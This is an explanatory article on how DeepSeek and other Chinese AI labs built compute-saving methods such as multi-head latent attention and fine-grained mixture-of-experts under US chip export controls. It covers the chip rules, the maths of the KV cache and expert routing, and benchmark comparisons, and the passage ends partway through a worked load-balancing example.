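# Efficiency innovation under compute scarcity at DeepSeek and other Chinese AI labs

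## The labs, the chip restrictions and the basic terms

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models and lets anyone download their weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled the best American models of the time on many tests. The company reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and that the final run cost under $6 million. US export controls barred Nvidia from selling its H100 chip in China, so Nvidia made the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, to comply with the rules.

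Since the chip restrictions began, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs have published a series of methods for training and running language models with less computation, memory or traffic between chips. Did the restrictions help produce these methods?

Chip shortages may have driven the labs' efficiency work, since a lab that cannot buy more chips has to get more out of the ones it has. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, lends this some support. It describes a network that could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, and attributes the actual figure of just over two thousand to "policy and regulatory constraints". But the same efficiency methods also save money for a lab that can buy any chip it likes, so their existence alone is weak evidence that shortages led to them. Better evidence would be a shortage of a particular resource,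 followed by a method that saves that resource. Looking for this pattern requires knowing what the labs could buy in each year and where a language model uses up a chip's resources.

### The labs

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative trading firm in Hangzhou, in the mid-2010s and used the firm's money to set up DeepSeek in 2023. Before the chip controls began, High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. DeepSeek therefore started with far more hardware than most young companies, and it always had other chips besides the 2,048 H800s.

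Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin and others founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, makes models for text, speech and video. Z.ai, known as Zhipu AI until 2025, was spun out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US government put Z.ai on the Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it almost any controlled goods. The Qwen team is part of Alibaba, the e-commerce group that also runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. Huawei, the telecommunications company in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and trains its own Pangu models on them.

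Compute has been scarcer for some of these companies than for others. Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with Google, xAI and Meta as companies that have clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. They count DeepSeek among the small teams.

### The first controls and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first chip rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence for any chip that could both do fast arithmetic and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100 and the H100 met both conditions. Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either figure, and it lowered the link speed to make the A800 and the H800, which Chinese companies could buy freely for about a year.

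Zhao and colleagues name two differences between the H800 and the H100. The H800 is slower at calculating with 64-bit numbers, which matters for physics simulations but hardly affects language models, because they train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The H800 also has a slower version of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between the chips inside one server, which runs at 400 GB/s compared with 900 GB/s on the H100. These totals cover both directions, so an H800 can send at most 200 GB/s, and about 160 GB/s in practice.

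The connections between servers kept their full speed. Each of DeepSeek's servers holds eight H800s and eight 50 GB/s network cards, one per chip. Zhao and colleagues say the cards compensate for the slow NVLink, though Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight such cards.

Accounts differ on whether the H800 also has slower memory than the H100. It probably does not. Zhao and colleagues discuss the hardware's weaknesses at length and ask manufacturers to fix them, but they mention no memory cut. The confusion most likely arose because Nvidia sold both chips in two forms, a module for large servers with memory bandwidth of about 3,350 GB/s and a plug-in card with about 2,000 GB/s. An H800 card therefore has slower memory than an H100 module, but so does an H100 card. DeepSeek used H800 modules.

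### Later controls, from the H20 to rented chips

A year later the US government closed the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) appeared on 25 October 2023, two days after the government had applied it to Nvidia's chips. It dropped the test of link speed, so a chip could be controlled for its total processing performance (TPP) alone. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The main limit was 4,800, and the H800's TPP is about 15,800, so H800 sales ended. By the time DeepSeek-V3 came out, nobody could legally ship the kind of chips it ran on to China.

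The rule also applied to Chinese companies abroad. It set a worldwide licensing requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The bureau reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

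Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory was larger and faster, and its chip-to-chip links ran at the full 900 GB/s. The 2022 rule had made fast links scarce without limiting arithmetic speed, and the 2023 rule did the reverse.

| Chip | Legal sale to China | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) |
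|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Barred since October 2022 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | Freely until April 2025, then by licence | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | By licence, case by case, since January 2026 | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed an export licence, which stopped sales to China. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Chinese labs still had Nvidia chips already in the country, Chinese chips such as Huawei's, and computing time in foreign data centres.

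In late 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could have the H200, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but kept that presumption for Chinese companies' sites abroad. It also capped shipments of a chip to China at half of what American customers had received. On paper, this loosened the controls considerably. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the change could shrink the performance gap the controls create from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

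In July a US official told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, roughly five times the number of chips in V3's cluster. About 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large imports, and Nvidia had stopped shipping (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Since 2025 Beijing has kept out chips that Washington was willing to license, which makes it hard to attribute the shortage to American policy alone.

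Renting remained the main way around the controls, because the rules on physical exports did not cover remote use. A Chinese lab could legally train on chips in Malaysia if someone else owned them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule that closed this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s, and V3's cluster would be 2.7 times that limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,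 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, but this does not help labs train language models.

The rule leaves Chinese labs with the chips already in China, domestic chips, smaller rentals, and any chips that both governments agree to license. By 26 November Nvidia had halted chip shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

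### How a language model processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (about 7,000 in DeepSeek-V3), and passes the vector through a stack of layers (61 in V3). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

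Attention works as follows. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *t*, it multiplies the query of *t* with the key of each token *j* up to and including *t* itself, which gives one score per token. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values:

output(t) = Σⱼ w(t,j) · v(j), where w(t,j) is proportional to exp(q(t) · k(j) / √d)

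Here *d* is the number of entries in each key. A high score means that the earlier token is relevant to the current one, as a noun is to a pronoun that refers to it. Each layer does this many times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each copy is called a "head". Every token's query is compared with every earlier token's key, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

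The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, because no token draws on later ones. Software therefore stores them in the KV cache and computes keys and values only for the new token. The cache avoids a great deal of repeated work but takes up memory. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 126 layers. For each token, every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, each consisting of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number. That makes 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or 516 kilobytes, per token. One user's conversation of 100,000 tokens fills about 52 GB, most of the memory of an H800.

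### Pre-training, post-training and inference

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct token more probable. Because the text already exists, the chips can process all its positions at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes 6 FLOP per token for each weight in use, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustment.

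Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with training on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Inference is the use of a model to produce text. It happens whenever someone sends a prompt, and also during reinforcement learning, where Zhao and colleagues call the speed of producing sample answers a critical bottleneck. A lab can have enough chips for training and still be short of them for inference. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek put daily caps on non-paying users and cut off long conversations to save compute. Long conversations have the largest KV caches.

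### Arithmetic, memory and links

A lab can run short of processing power, memory or connections between chips, and having more of one does not make up for a lack of another.

A chip's arithmetic speed, the number of FLOP it performs per second, usually sets the pace of pre-training. Memory limits a lab in two ways, through how much it holds and how fast the chip can read it. Memory speed is what mainly limits inference. An H800 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. But when it produces text for a single user, it reads each two-byte weight and does one multiplication and one addition with it, which is one operation per byte. The arithmetic units are then idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users together helps, since the chip can read the weights once for all of them, but every user still needs a separate KV cache. The imbalance is worse in newer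 chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double.

The links between chips matter once a model is too large for one chip. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB even at one byte each. A server with eight H800s has 640 GB of memory, so the model has to span at least two servers, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer for every token.

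These methods save different resources. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by shrinking the KV cache. Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic by using only a fraction of their weights for each token, but they add traffic between chips. Eight-bit training somewhat eases the limits on memory, arithmetic and traffic between chips. GRPO saves memory and arithmetic by removing a second network from reinforcement learning. Sparse attention reduces the number of earlier tokens that each new token attends to.

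For language models, the H800's one real handicap was its slower links to other chips (see the table of chips). A method that saves memory cannot have been a response to that handicap. If the controls prompted it, they must have done so in some other way, most plausibly by limiting how many chips DeepSeek could buy.

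## Multi-head latent attention: storing less per token

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, and kept it in V3. MLA shrinks the KV cache, so a chip can hold more conversations, or longer ones. The chip also generates text faster, because it rereads the whole cache for every token and a smaller cache takes less time to read.

### Why the cache slows generation

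A single H800 would need about 15 milliseconds to read Llama 3.1 405B's 52 GB cache for a 100,000-token conversation. Reading it once for each new token would limit the user to about 65 tokens per second, even before counting the time to read the model's weights.

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out how the problem grows. During generation, the ratio of memory access to arithmetic is roughly proportional to

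n/d + 1/b

where *n* is the length of the text, *d* the size of a token's vector and *b* the number of texts the chip processes together. The term 1/b comes from reading the weights, which users can share, and n/d from reading keys and values, which they cannot. Shrinking n/d takes either shorter texts or a smaller cache.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

Shazeer, at Google, proposed multi-query attention (MQA). Each attention head keeps its own query, but all heads share one key and one value per token, which divides the n/d term by the number of heads. In a small translation model with eight heads, the decoder's time per token decreased from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5. Training time hardly changed, since training does not depend on the cache.

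MQA proved harder to use on larger models. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, also at Google, found in *GQA* (2023) that models trained with MQA from scratch had frequent spikes in their training error and then failed completely when fine-tuned on long inputs. They proposed grouped-query attention (GQA), a compromise in which each group of heads shares a key and a value. They converted T5-XXL, an existing Google model, to both designs and trained each version a little further. The original averaged 47.2 points on summarization, translation and question answering and took 1.51 seconds per sample. The MQA version scored 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds, while the GQA version, with eight groups, scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds.

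GQA kept most of MQA's speed with almost no loss of quality, and it became the usual design. Llama 3.1 405B uses it, with 16 query heads per group, and so did DeepSeek's 67B model, the predecessor of V2. Google had no shortage of chips when its researchers developed MQA and GQA. Interest in a smaller cache therefore predates the export controls and can be explained without them.

### How MLA compresses keys and values

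Heads that share a key can no longer look for different things in the same token. MLA gives every head its own keys and values again, but stores only one short vector per token from which the model can compute them all. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps. Let h(t) be the vector of token *t* as it enters the layer, with 7,168 numbers. For each head *i*, the layer computes:

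c(t) = W_D · h(t), the latent vector, with 512 numbers

k_i(t) = W_K,i · c(t), the key of head *i*, with 128 numbers

v_i(t) = W_V,i · c(t), the value of head *i*, with 128 numbers

The model learns all these matrices in training. W_D is the down-projection, and W_K,i and W_V,i are the up-projections. The cache holds c(t) in place of the 32,768 numbers that make up the keys and values of 128 heads. This works only if those numbers are highly redundant. Earlier measurements cited in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) suggest that they are, because a few directions account for almost all the variation among a model's keys. V3 also compresses its queries, to 1,536 numbers, which saves memory during training but does not shrink the cache.

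Taken literally, these equations would save storage and waste everything else. For each new token, the model would have to rebuild 32,768 numbers per layer for every earlier token in the text. A rearrangement avoids this:

q_i(t) · k_i(j) = q_i(t) · (W_K,i · c(j)) = (W_K,iᵀ · q_i(t)) · c(j)

On the right-hand side, the up-projection acts on the query. The model transforms the new token's query once and compares the result directly with the stored latent vectors, so it never computes the old keys. For the values, the model likewise takes the weighted sum of the latent vectors first, then applies W_V,i once to the sum. Engineers call this absorption because the key up-projection can merge with the matrix that produces the queries, and the value up-projection with the matrix that produces the layer's output.

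Whether to merge the two matrices in advance depends on the chip. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, point out that a merged matrix saves arithmetic but takes longer to read from memory. With V3's dimensions, it has three times as many entries as the two matrices it replaces. In their single-user simulations, multiplying the two matrices again at each step was faster except on chips whose arithmetic was unusually slow relative to their memory.

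### Why positions need a separate key

The score q · k by itself contains no information about word order. Most current models add it with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. The score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Applied to MLA's keys, the rotation would sit in the middle of the product:

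q_i(t)ᵀ · R(j − t) · W_K,i · c(j)

R(j − t) is different for every earlier token *j*. The model could no longer transform the query once and reuse it, which is the step that makes absorption worthwhile. As Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, explain, DeepSeek's solution was to keep position out of the compressed keys and put it in a small key of its own:

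k_R(t) = RoPE(W_R · h(t)), with 64 numbers, shared by all heads

score_i(t, j) = (q_i(t) · k_i(j) + q_R,i(t) · k_R(j)) / √(128 + 64)

Each head has a matching 64-number query, q_R,i, and adds the two products. The cache has to hold k_R(t) as well as c(t).

### The size of the cache

V3 therefore stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, that makes 70,272 bytes per token. The table compares this with what a model of V3's shape would store under the other designs.

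| Attention in a model with V3's 61 layers and 128 heads | Numbers per token and layer | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for all heads | 32,768 | 3,997,696 |
| GQA with 8 groups | 2,048 | 249,856 |
| MLA | 576 | 70,272 |
| MQA | 256 | 31,232 |

*Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports a 57-fold saving, which is correct compared with storing separate keys and values for every head. But few developers of large models still did that by 2024. Compared with eight-group GQA, the saving is 3.6-fold.

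Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which stores 516,096 bytes per token, 7.3 times as much as V3. Llama's 126 layers, roughly twice as many as V3 has, account for a factor of about 2, and MLA accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.6. The cache for the 100,000-token conversation would take up 52 GB with Llama and 7 GB with V3.

### Does compression make the model worse?

DeepSeek tested this and reported the results in an appendix to its 2024 paper on V2. It first trained three models of about 7 billion weights on 1.33 trillion tokens, identical except for their attention. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the model with separate keys and values scored 45.2, compared with 41.2 for GQA with eight groups and 37.9 for MQA. The penalty for GQA was much larger than Ainslie and colleagues had found, which gave DeepSeek a reason to look for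 an alternative.

It then compared MLA with standard attention in mixture-of-experts models of two sizes. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and C-Eval and CMMLU are sets of Chinese exam questions.

| | Small, standard | Small, MLA | Large, standard | Large, MLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights (billion) | 15.8 | 15.7 | 250.8 | 247.4 |
| Active weights (billion) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
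| Training tokens (billion) | 1,330 | 1,330 | 420 | 420 |
| Numbers cached per token | 110,600 | 15,600 | 860,200 | 34,600 |
| BBH | 37.9 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | 48.7 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| C-Eval | 51.6 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| CMMLU | 52.3 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 62.5 |

MLA did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and in the large model it used fewer active weights and a cache 4% the size. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, because compressed keys and values cannot contain more information than full ones. They suspect that the separate position key explains the gain, and note that DeepSeek published no ablation of that key.

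Zadouri and colleagues at Princeton compared the designs independently in much smaller models. With 876 million weights, MLA averaged 56.7% on seven benchmarks, against 56.0% for standard attention and 56.9% for GQA with four groups. Enlarging the position key from 32 to 48 numbers raised MLA to 57.8%, which fits Wang and Kantarcioglu's suspicion. With 1.47 billion weights, MLA came last at 59.1%, a point behind both alternatives, although it predicted text slightly better than standard attention did. One-point differences are hard to distinguish from chance at this scale. MLA probably matches standard attention, but the evidence that it does better comes mainly from DeepSeek's large models. DeepSeek's V2 paper also doesn't compare MLA directly with GQA, the design MLA had to replace.

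Z.ai compared MLA with GQA while developing GLM-5, and MLA scored lower at first. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 48.9 on BBH with MLA and 53.3 with GQA. The problem was how MLA interacted with Muon, the algorithm Z.ai used to adjust the weights. Muon evens out the adjustments across a whole matrix, and MLA's up-projections for all heads shared the same matrices. Once Z.ai split these by head, the BBH score rose to 51.8. Z.ai considers the gap closed, although MLA still trailed GQA on three of the four published tests.

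### What V2 gained over DeepSeek's 67B model

DeepSeek said V2 needed 93.3% less KV cache than its 67B model and could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast, though neither figure measures the effect of MLA alone.

The 67B model had 95 layers and GQA with eight groups, so it stored 389,120 bytes per token. V2 has 60 layers, and at 2 bytes per number, MLA alone would cut its cache to 69,120 bytes per token, 82% less. DeepSeek reached a 93.3% cut by also compressing each stored number to about 6 bits. The 5.76-fold speedup also came from using 21 billion weights per token, where the older model used all 67 billion, and from serving V2 with 8-bit weights. MLA's share of the speedup is unknown.

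### More arithmetic, and harder engineering

Absorption makes every head work with longer vectors. For each cached token, a head in GQA multiplies 128 numbers to get a score and 128 more to add up the values. A head in MLA multiplies 576 and 512, more than four times as many. On an H800 this extra work adds almost no time, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data loads from memory. V3's attention performs about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads, and the chip can perform 295 in the time it takes to read a byte. Zadouri and colleagues confirmed on the equally fast H100 that MLA comes close to using the chip fully.

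According to *GLM-5*, DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads to suit the H800, and that number is wrong for other hardware. Z.ai cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which reduced computation during generation and left training computation unchanged.

Whether V3's version of MLA speeds up attention depends on the chip's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. At peak speeds, an H800 would get through V3's attention 3.6 times as fast with MLA as with eight-group GQA. An H20, which can perform only 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, would need almost twice as long with MLA as with GQA, though MLA's smaller cache would still leave room for more users.

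MLA also loses some of its advantage when several chips share the work. Engineers often divide the heads among the chips, and with GQA each chip then stores only the keys and values of its own heads. In MLA every head needs the whole latent vector, so every chip keeps a full copy. When the heads are divided among four chips, MLA and eight-group GQA use about the same memory per chip. DeepSeek can avoid the copies by assigning different users to different chips, but then some chips sit idle while others finish long texts. Zadouri and colleagues split the latent vector into parts that belong to separate groups of heads. On eight H100s, their variant served up to twice as many tokens per second as MLA with a full copy on each chip.

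### Conversion and adoption

A lab can convert an existing GQA model to MLA instead of training a new one. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) shows that the two are algebraically equivalent without rotary positions, but that exact conversion is impossible with them. The conversion methods therefore differ mainly in how they limit the resulting errors. *TransMLA* (2025) describes a conversion of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that kept the cache the same size and used MLA's greater flexibility to improve the model. MHA2MLA, also from 2025, aims to shrink the cache. It keeps the rotation only in the parts of the queries and keys that contribute most to the attention scores, compresses the rest, and repairs the errors with further training. *CARE* (2026) improves the compression by accounting for which directions the model's data use, and reports higher accuracy at the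 same cache size.

These conversions also run on Chinese chips, with mixed results. *MLAfication* (2026) reports speeds for one converted model on Huawei's Ascend 910B. With a latent vector of 512 numbers, the model produced 0.83 to 1.46 times as many tokens per second as the GQA original, and was slower in three of twelve settings. With 128 numbers, it ran at up to 4 times the original's speed.

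Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) uses MLA with half as many attention heads as V3. Z.ai switched to MLA with GLM-5, and the French company Mistral did the same with Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, although export controls did not keep Mistral from buying Nvidia's best chips. Alibaba stayed with GQA in Qwen3.

DeepSeek kept MLA through V3.2, which added a mechanism that selects which tokens to attend to, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a new attention design that replaces it. One stored vector still serves all heads as both key and value, much as in MLA after absorption, but each vector now covers several tokens. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a further reduction in the part of the cache that grows with the text, to 890 bytes per token, partly from sharing the cache between layers.

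## Fine-grained mixture-of-experts: computing less per token

MLA reduces the memory a model needs to generate text but hardly changes the amount of computation needed for training. DeepSeek reduced that computation with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design.

Most of a large model's weights are in its feed-forward networks, and an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token, so training it takes about one-eighteenth as much arithmetic as training a dense model of the same size. The dense model would probably be better, so the benefit of MoE depends on how much quality is lost.

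### How a router chooses experts

Each MoE layer has a router, which holds one learned vector e_i for every expert *i*. It multiplies this vector with the token's vector u(t) and turns the result into a positive score:

s_i(t) = G(u(t) · e_i)

G is a simple fixed function. The router picks the K experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds their outputs to the token's vector:

output(t) = u(t) + Σ s_i(t) · FFN_i(u(t)), summed over the K chosen experts

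The router can learn from its choices because the score multiplies the expert's output. If that output helps predict the next token, training raises the expert's score for similar tokens.

Google researchers developed this layer well before the chip controls. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes layers with up to thousands of experts, in which the model evaluates only a handful per example. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) put such layers into a transformer for translation and sent each token to two experts. Enlarging the model 16-fold, to 600 billion weights, raised training compute only 3.6-fold. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) used a single expert per token, and its models trained up to seven times as fast as a dense model that did the same amount of arithmetic per token. Shazeer, who also proposed multi-query attention, co-wrote all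 three papers.

### Smaller experts and shared experts

DeepSeek introduced its version in January 2024 in *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which identified two weaknesses in the Google designs. With only 8 or 16 experts in a layer, each has to handle many unrelated kinds of text. Several experts may also learn the same common knowledge, which wastes weights.

They addressed the first problem by splitting the experts into smaller ones. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses two, the router can choose among 120 pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives the layer 64 small experts, and each token can use eight of them. The number of weights and the amount of arithmetic stay the same, but the router can now choose among 4,426,165,368 combinations.

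DeepSeekMoE addresses the second problem by setting aside one or more shared experts that process every token, so that the others need not each learn the basics. This makes routing somewhat less flexible. With one shared expert, the router chooses 7 of the remaining 63, which leaves about 553 million combinations. V3 has one shared expert and 256 routed experts in each MoE layer, and each token uses eight of the routed experts.

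Dai and colleagues first compared designs in small models, each trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Loss on the Pile, a large collection of text, is lower when a model predicts the text better. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the sensible continuation of a passage, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | Total weights (billion) | Trillion FLOP per 2,000 tokens | Pile loss | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
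|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.060 | 38.8 | 4.9 |
| Hash Layer | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.932 | 46.2 | 6.5 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.881 | 49.1 | 8.9 |
| GShard | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.867 | 50.5 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.808 | 54.8 | 16.6 |
| Dense, all experts always active | 2.0 | 24.6 | 1.806 | 55.1 | 16.5 |

DeepSeekMoE nearly matched a dense model that did almost six times as much arithmetic. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to reach the same loss as DeepSeekMoE.

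The Hash Layer model assigns tokens to experts with a fixed rule instead of a learned router. Surprisingly, it achieved about 70% of the Switch Transformer's improvement over the small dense model. Most of the Switch Transformer's improvement therefore came from having more weights rather than from learning which ones to use for each token.

Both of DeepSeek's changes seem to help. Performance rose as Dai and colleagues went from 16 experts to 32 and then 64, and adding a shared expert to GShard improved most scores. The number of shared experts hardly mattered. When they switched off the shared expert in a finished model and used one more routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. But a network that has learned to rely on a component will usually do badly without it, so this result doesn't show how a model trained without a shared expert would perform.

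### How much arithmetic the design saves

Dai and colleagues then trained two larger models and compared each with a dense DeepSeek model trained on the same data. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

| | Dense 7B | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Dense 67B | GShard 137B | DeepSeekMoE 145B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active weights (billion) | 6.9 | 2.8 | 67.4 | 21.6 | 22.2 |
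| Training tokens (billion) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 245 | 245 | 245 |
| Arithmetic relative to dense | 100% | 40.5% | 100% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| HellaSwag | 75.4 | 77.1 | 74.8 | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| TriviaQA | 59.7 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| GSM8K | 17.4 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| HumanEval | 26.2 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| MMLU | 48.2 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 39.4 |
| CMMLU | 47.2 | 42.5 | 40.6 | 25.4 | 35.9 |

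The MoE models were better at recalling facts and clearly worse at multiple-choice exams. Dai and colleagues attribute the weaker exam results to attention, because the 16B model has only 0.5 billion attention weights, compared with 2.5 billion in the dense 7B model. They had seen the same weakness in a 7B model with multi-query attention. If they are right, a lab can fix the problem by giving attention a larger share of the weights, without giving up MoE.

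Overall, DeepSeekMoE did about as well as the dense models while using 2.5 to 3.5 times less arithmetic. The larger comparison is less conclusive because training stopped after 245 billion tokens, about an eighth of what the 16B model received. The ranking could have changed with full training.

### Routing collapse and the balancing loss

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to get more tokens early learns faster and produces more useful output, so the router picks it more often, while the other experts hardly learn anything. Researchers call this routing collapse. Even a milder imbalance wastes time when the experts are on different chips, because all the chips have to wait for the busiest one.

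The Google designs limited how many tokens an expert could take, and tokens over the limit skipped the layer. They also added a penalty to the training objective, the balancing loss. In the form that DeepSeek used, it is

L = α · Σ f_i · P_i

where f_i is the number of tokens that chose expert *i* divided by its fair share, P_i is the expert's average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training cannot adjust f_i directly, since a count jumps whenever a token switches experts. But it can lower P_i, and the penalty on P_i is larger for busier experts.

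But this also lowers a busy expert's score for tokens that need that expert. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, varied α between 0 and 0.01. Low values left the load unbalanced, and high values made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the same conflict between balance and specialization.

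### A bias for each expert

Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, proposed an alternative that V3 adopted. Each expert gets a bias b_i, which starts at zero. The router picks the experts with the highest s_i + b_i, but the layer still weights their outputs by s_i alone. After each batch, the training software compares the number of tokens that each expert received, c_i, with the average:

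b_i ← b_i + u · sign(average − c_i)

An expert's bias falls by *u* if it is overloaded and rises by *u* if it is underloaded. DeepSeek set *u* to 0.001 for most of V3's training and to zero for the last 500 billion tokens.

In this example, there are four experts, A to D, and a batch of four tokens that use one expert each, so the fair load is one token per expert. To keep the example short, every batch contains the same tokens with the same scores, and *u* is 0.1.

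| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A | A | A |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A | A | B |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | A | C | C |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | B | B | D |

In the first batch, A gets three tokens, B gets one, and C and D get none. The first update sets A's bias to −0.1, leaves B's at zero, and sets C's and D's to +0.1. Token 3 now scores 0.60 for A and 0.65 for C, so it moves to C.

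In the second batch, expert A still has two tokens and expert D has none, so the second update lowers A's bias to −0.2 and raises D's to +0.2. Token 2 then moves to B (0.65, against 0.60 for A) and token 4 moves to D (0.65, against 0.60 for B), which leaves every expert with one token.

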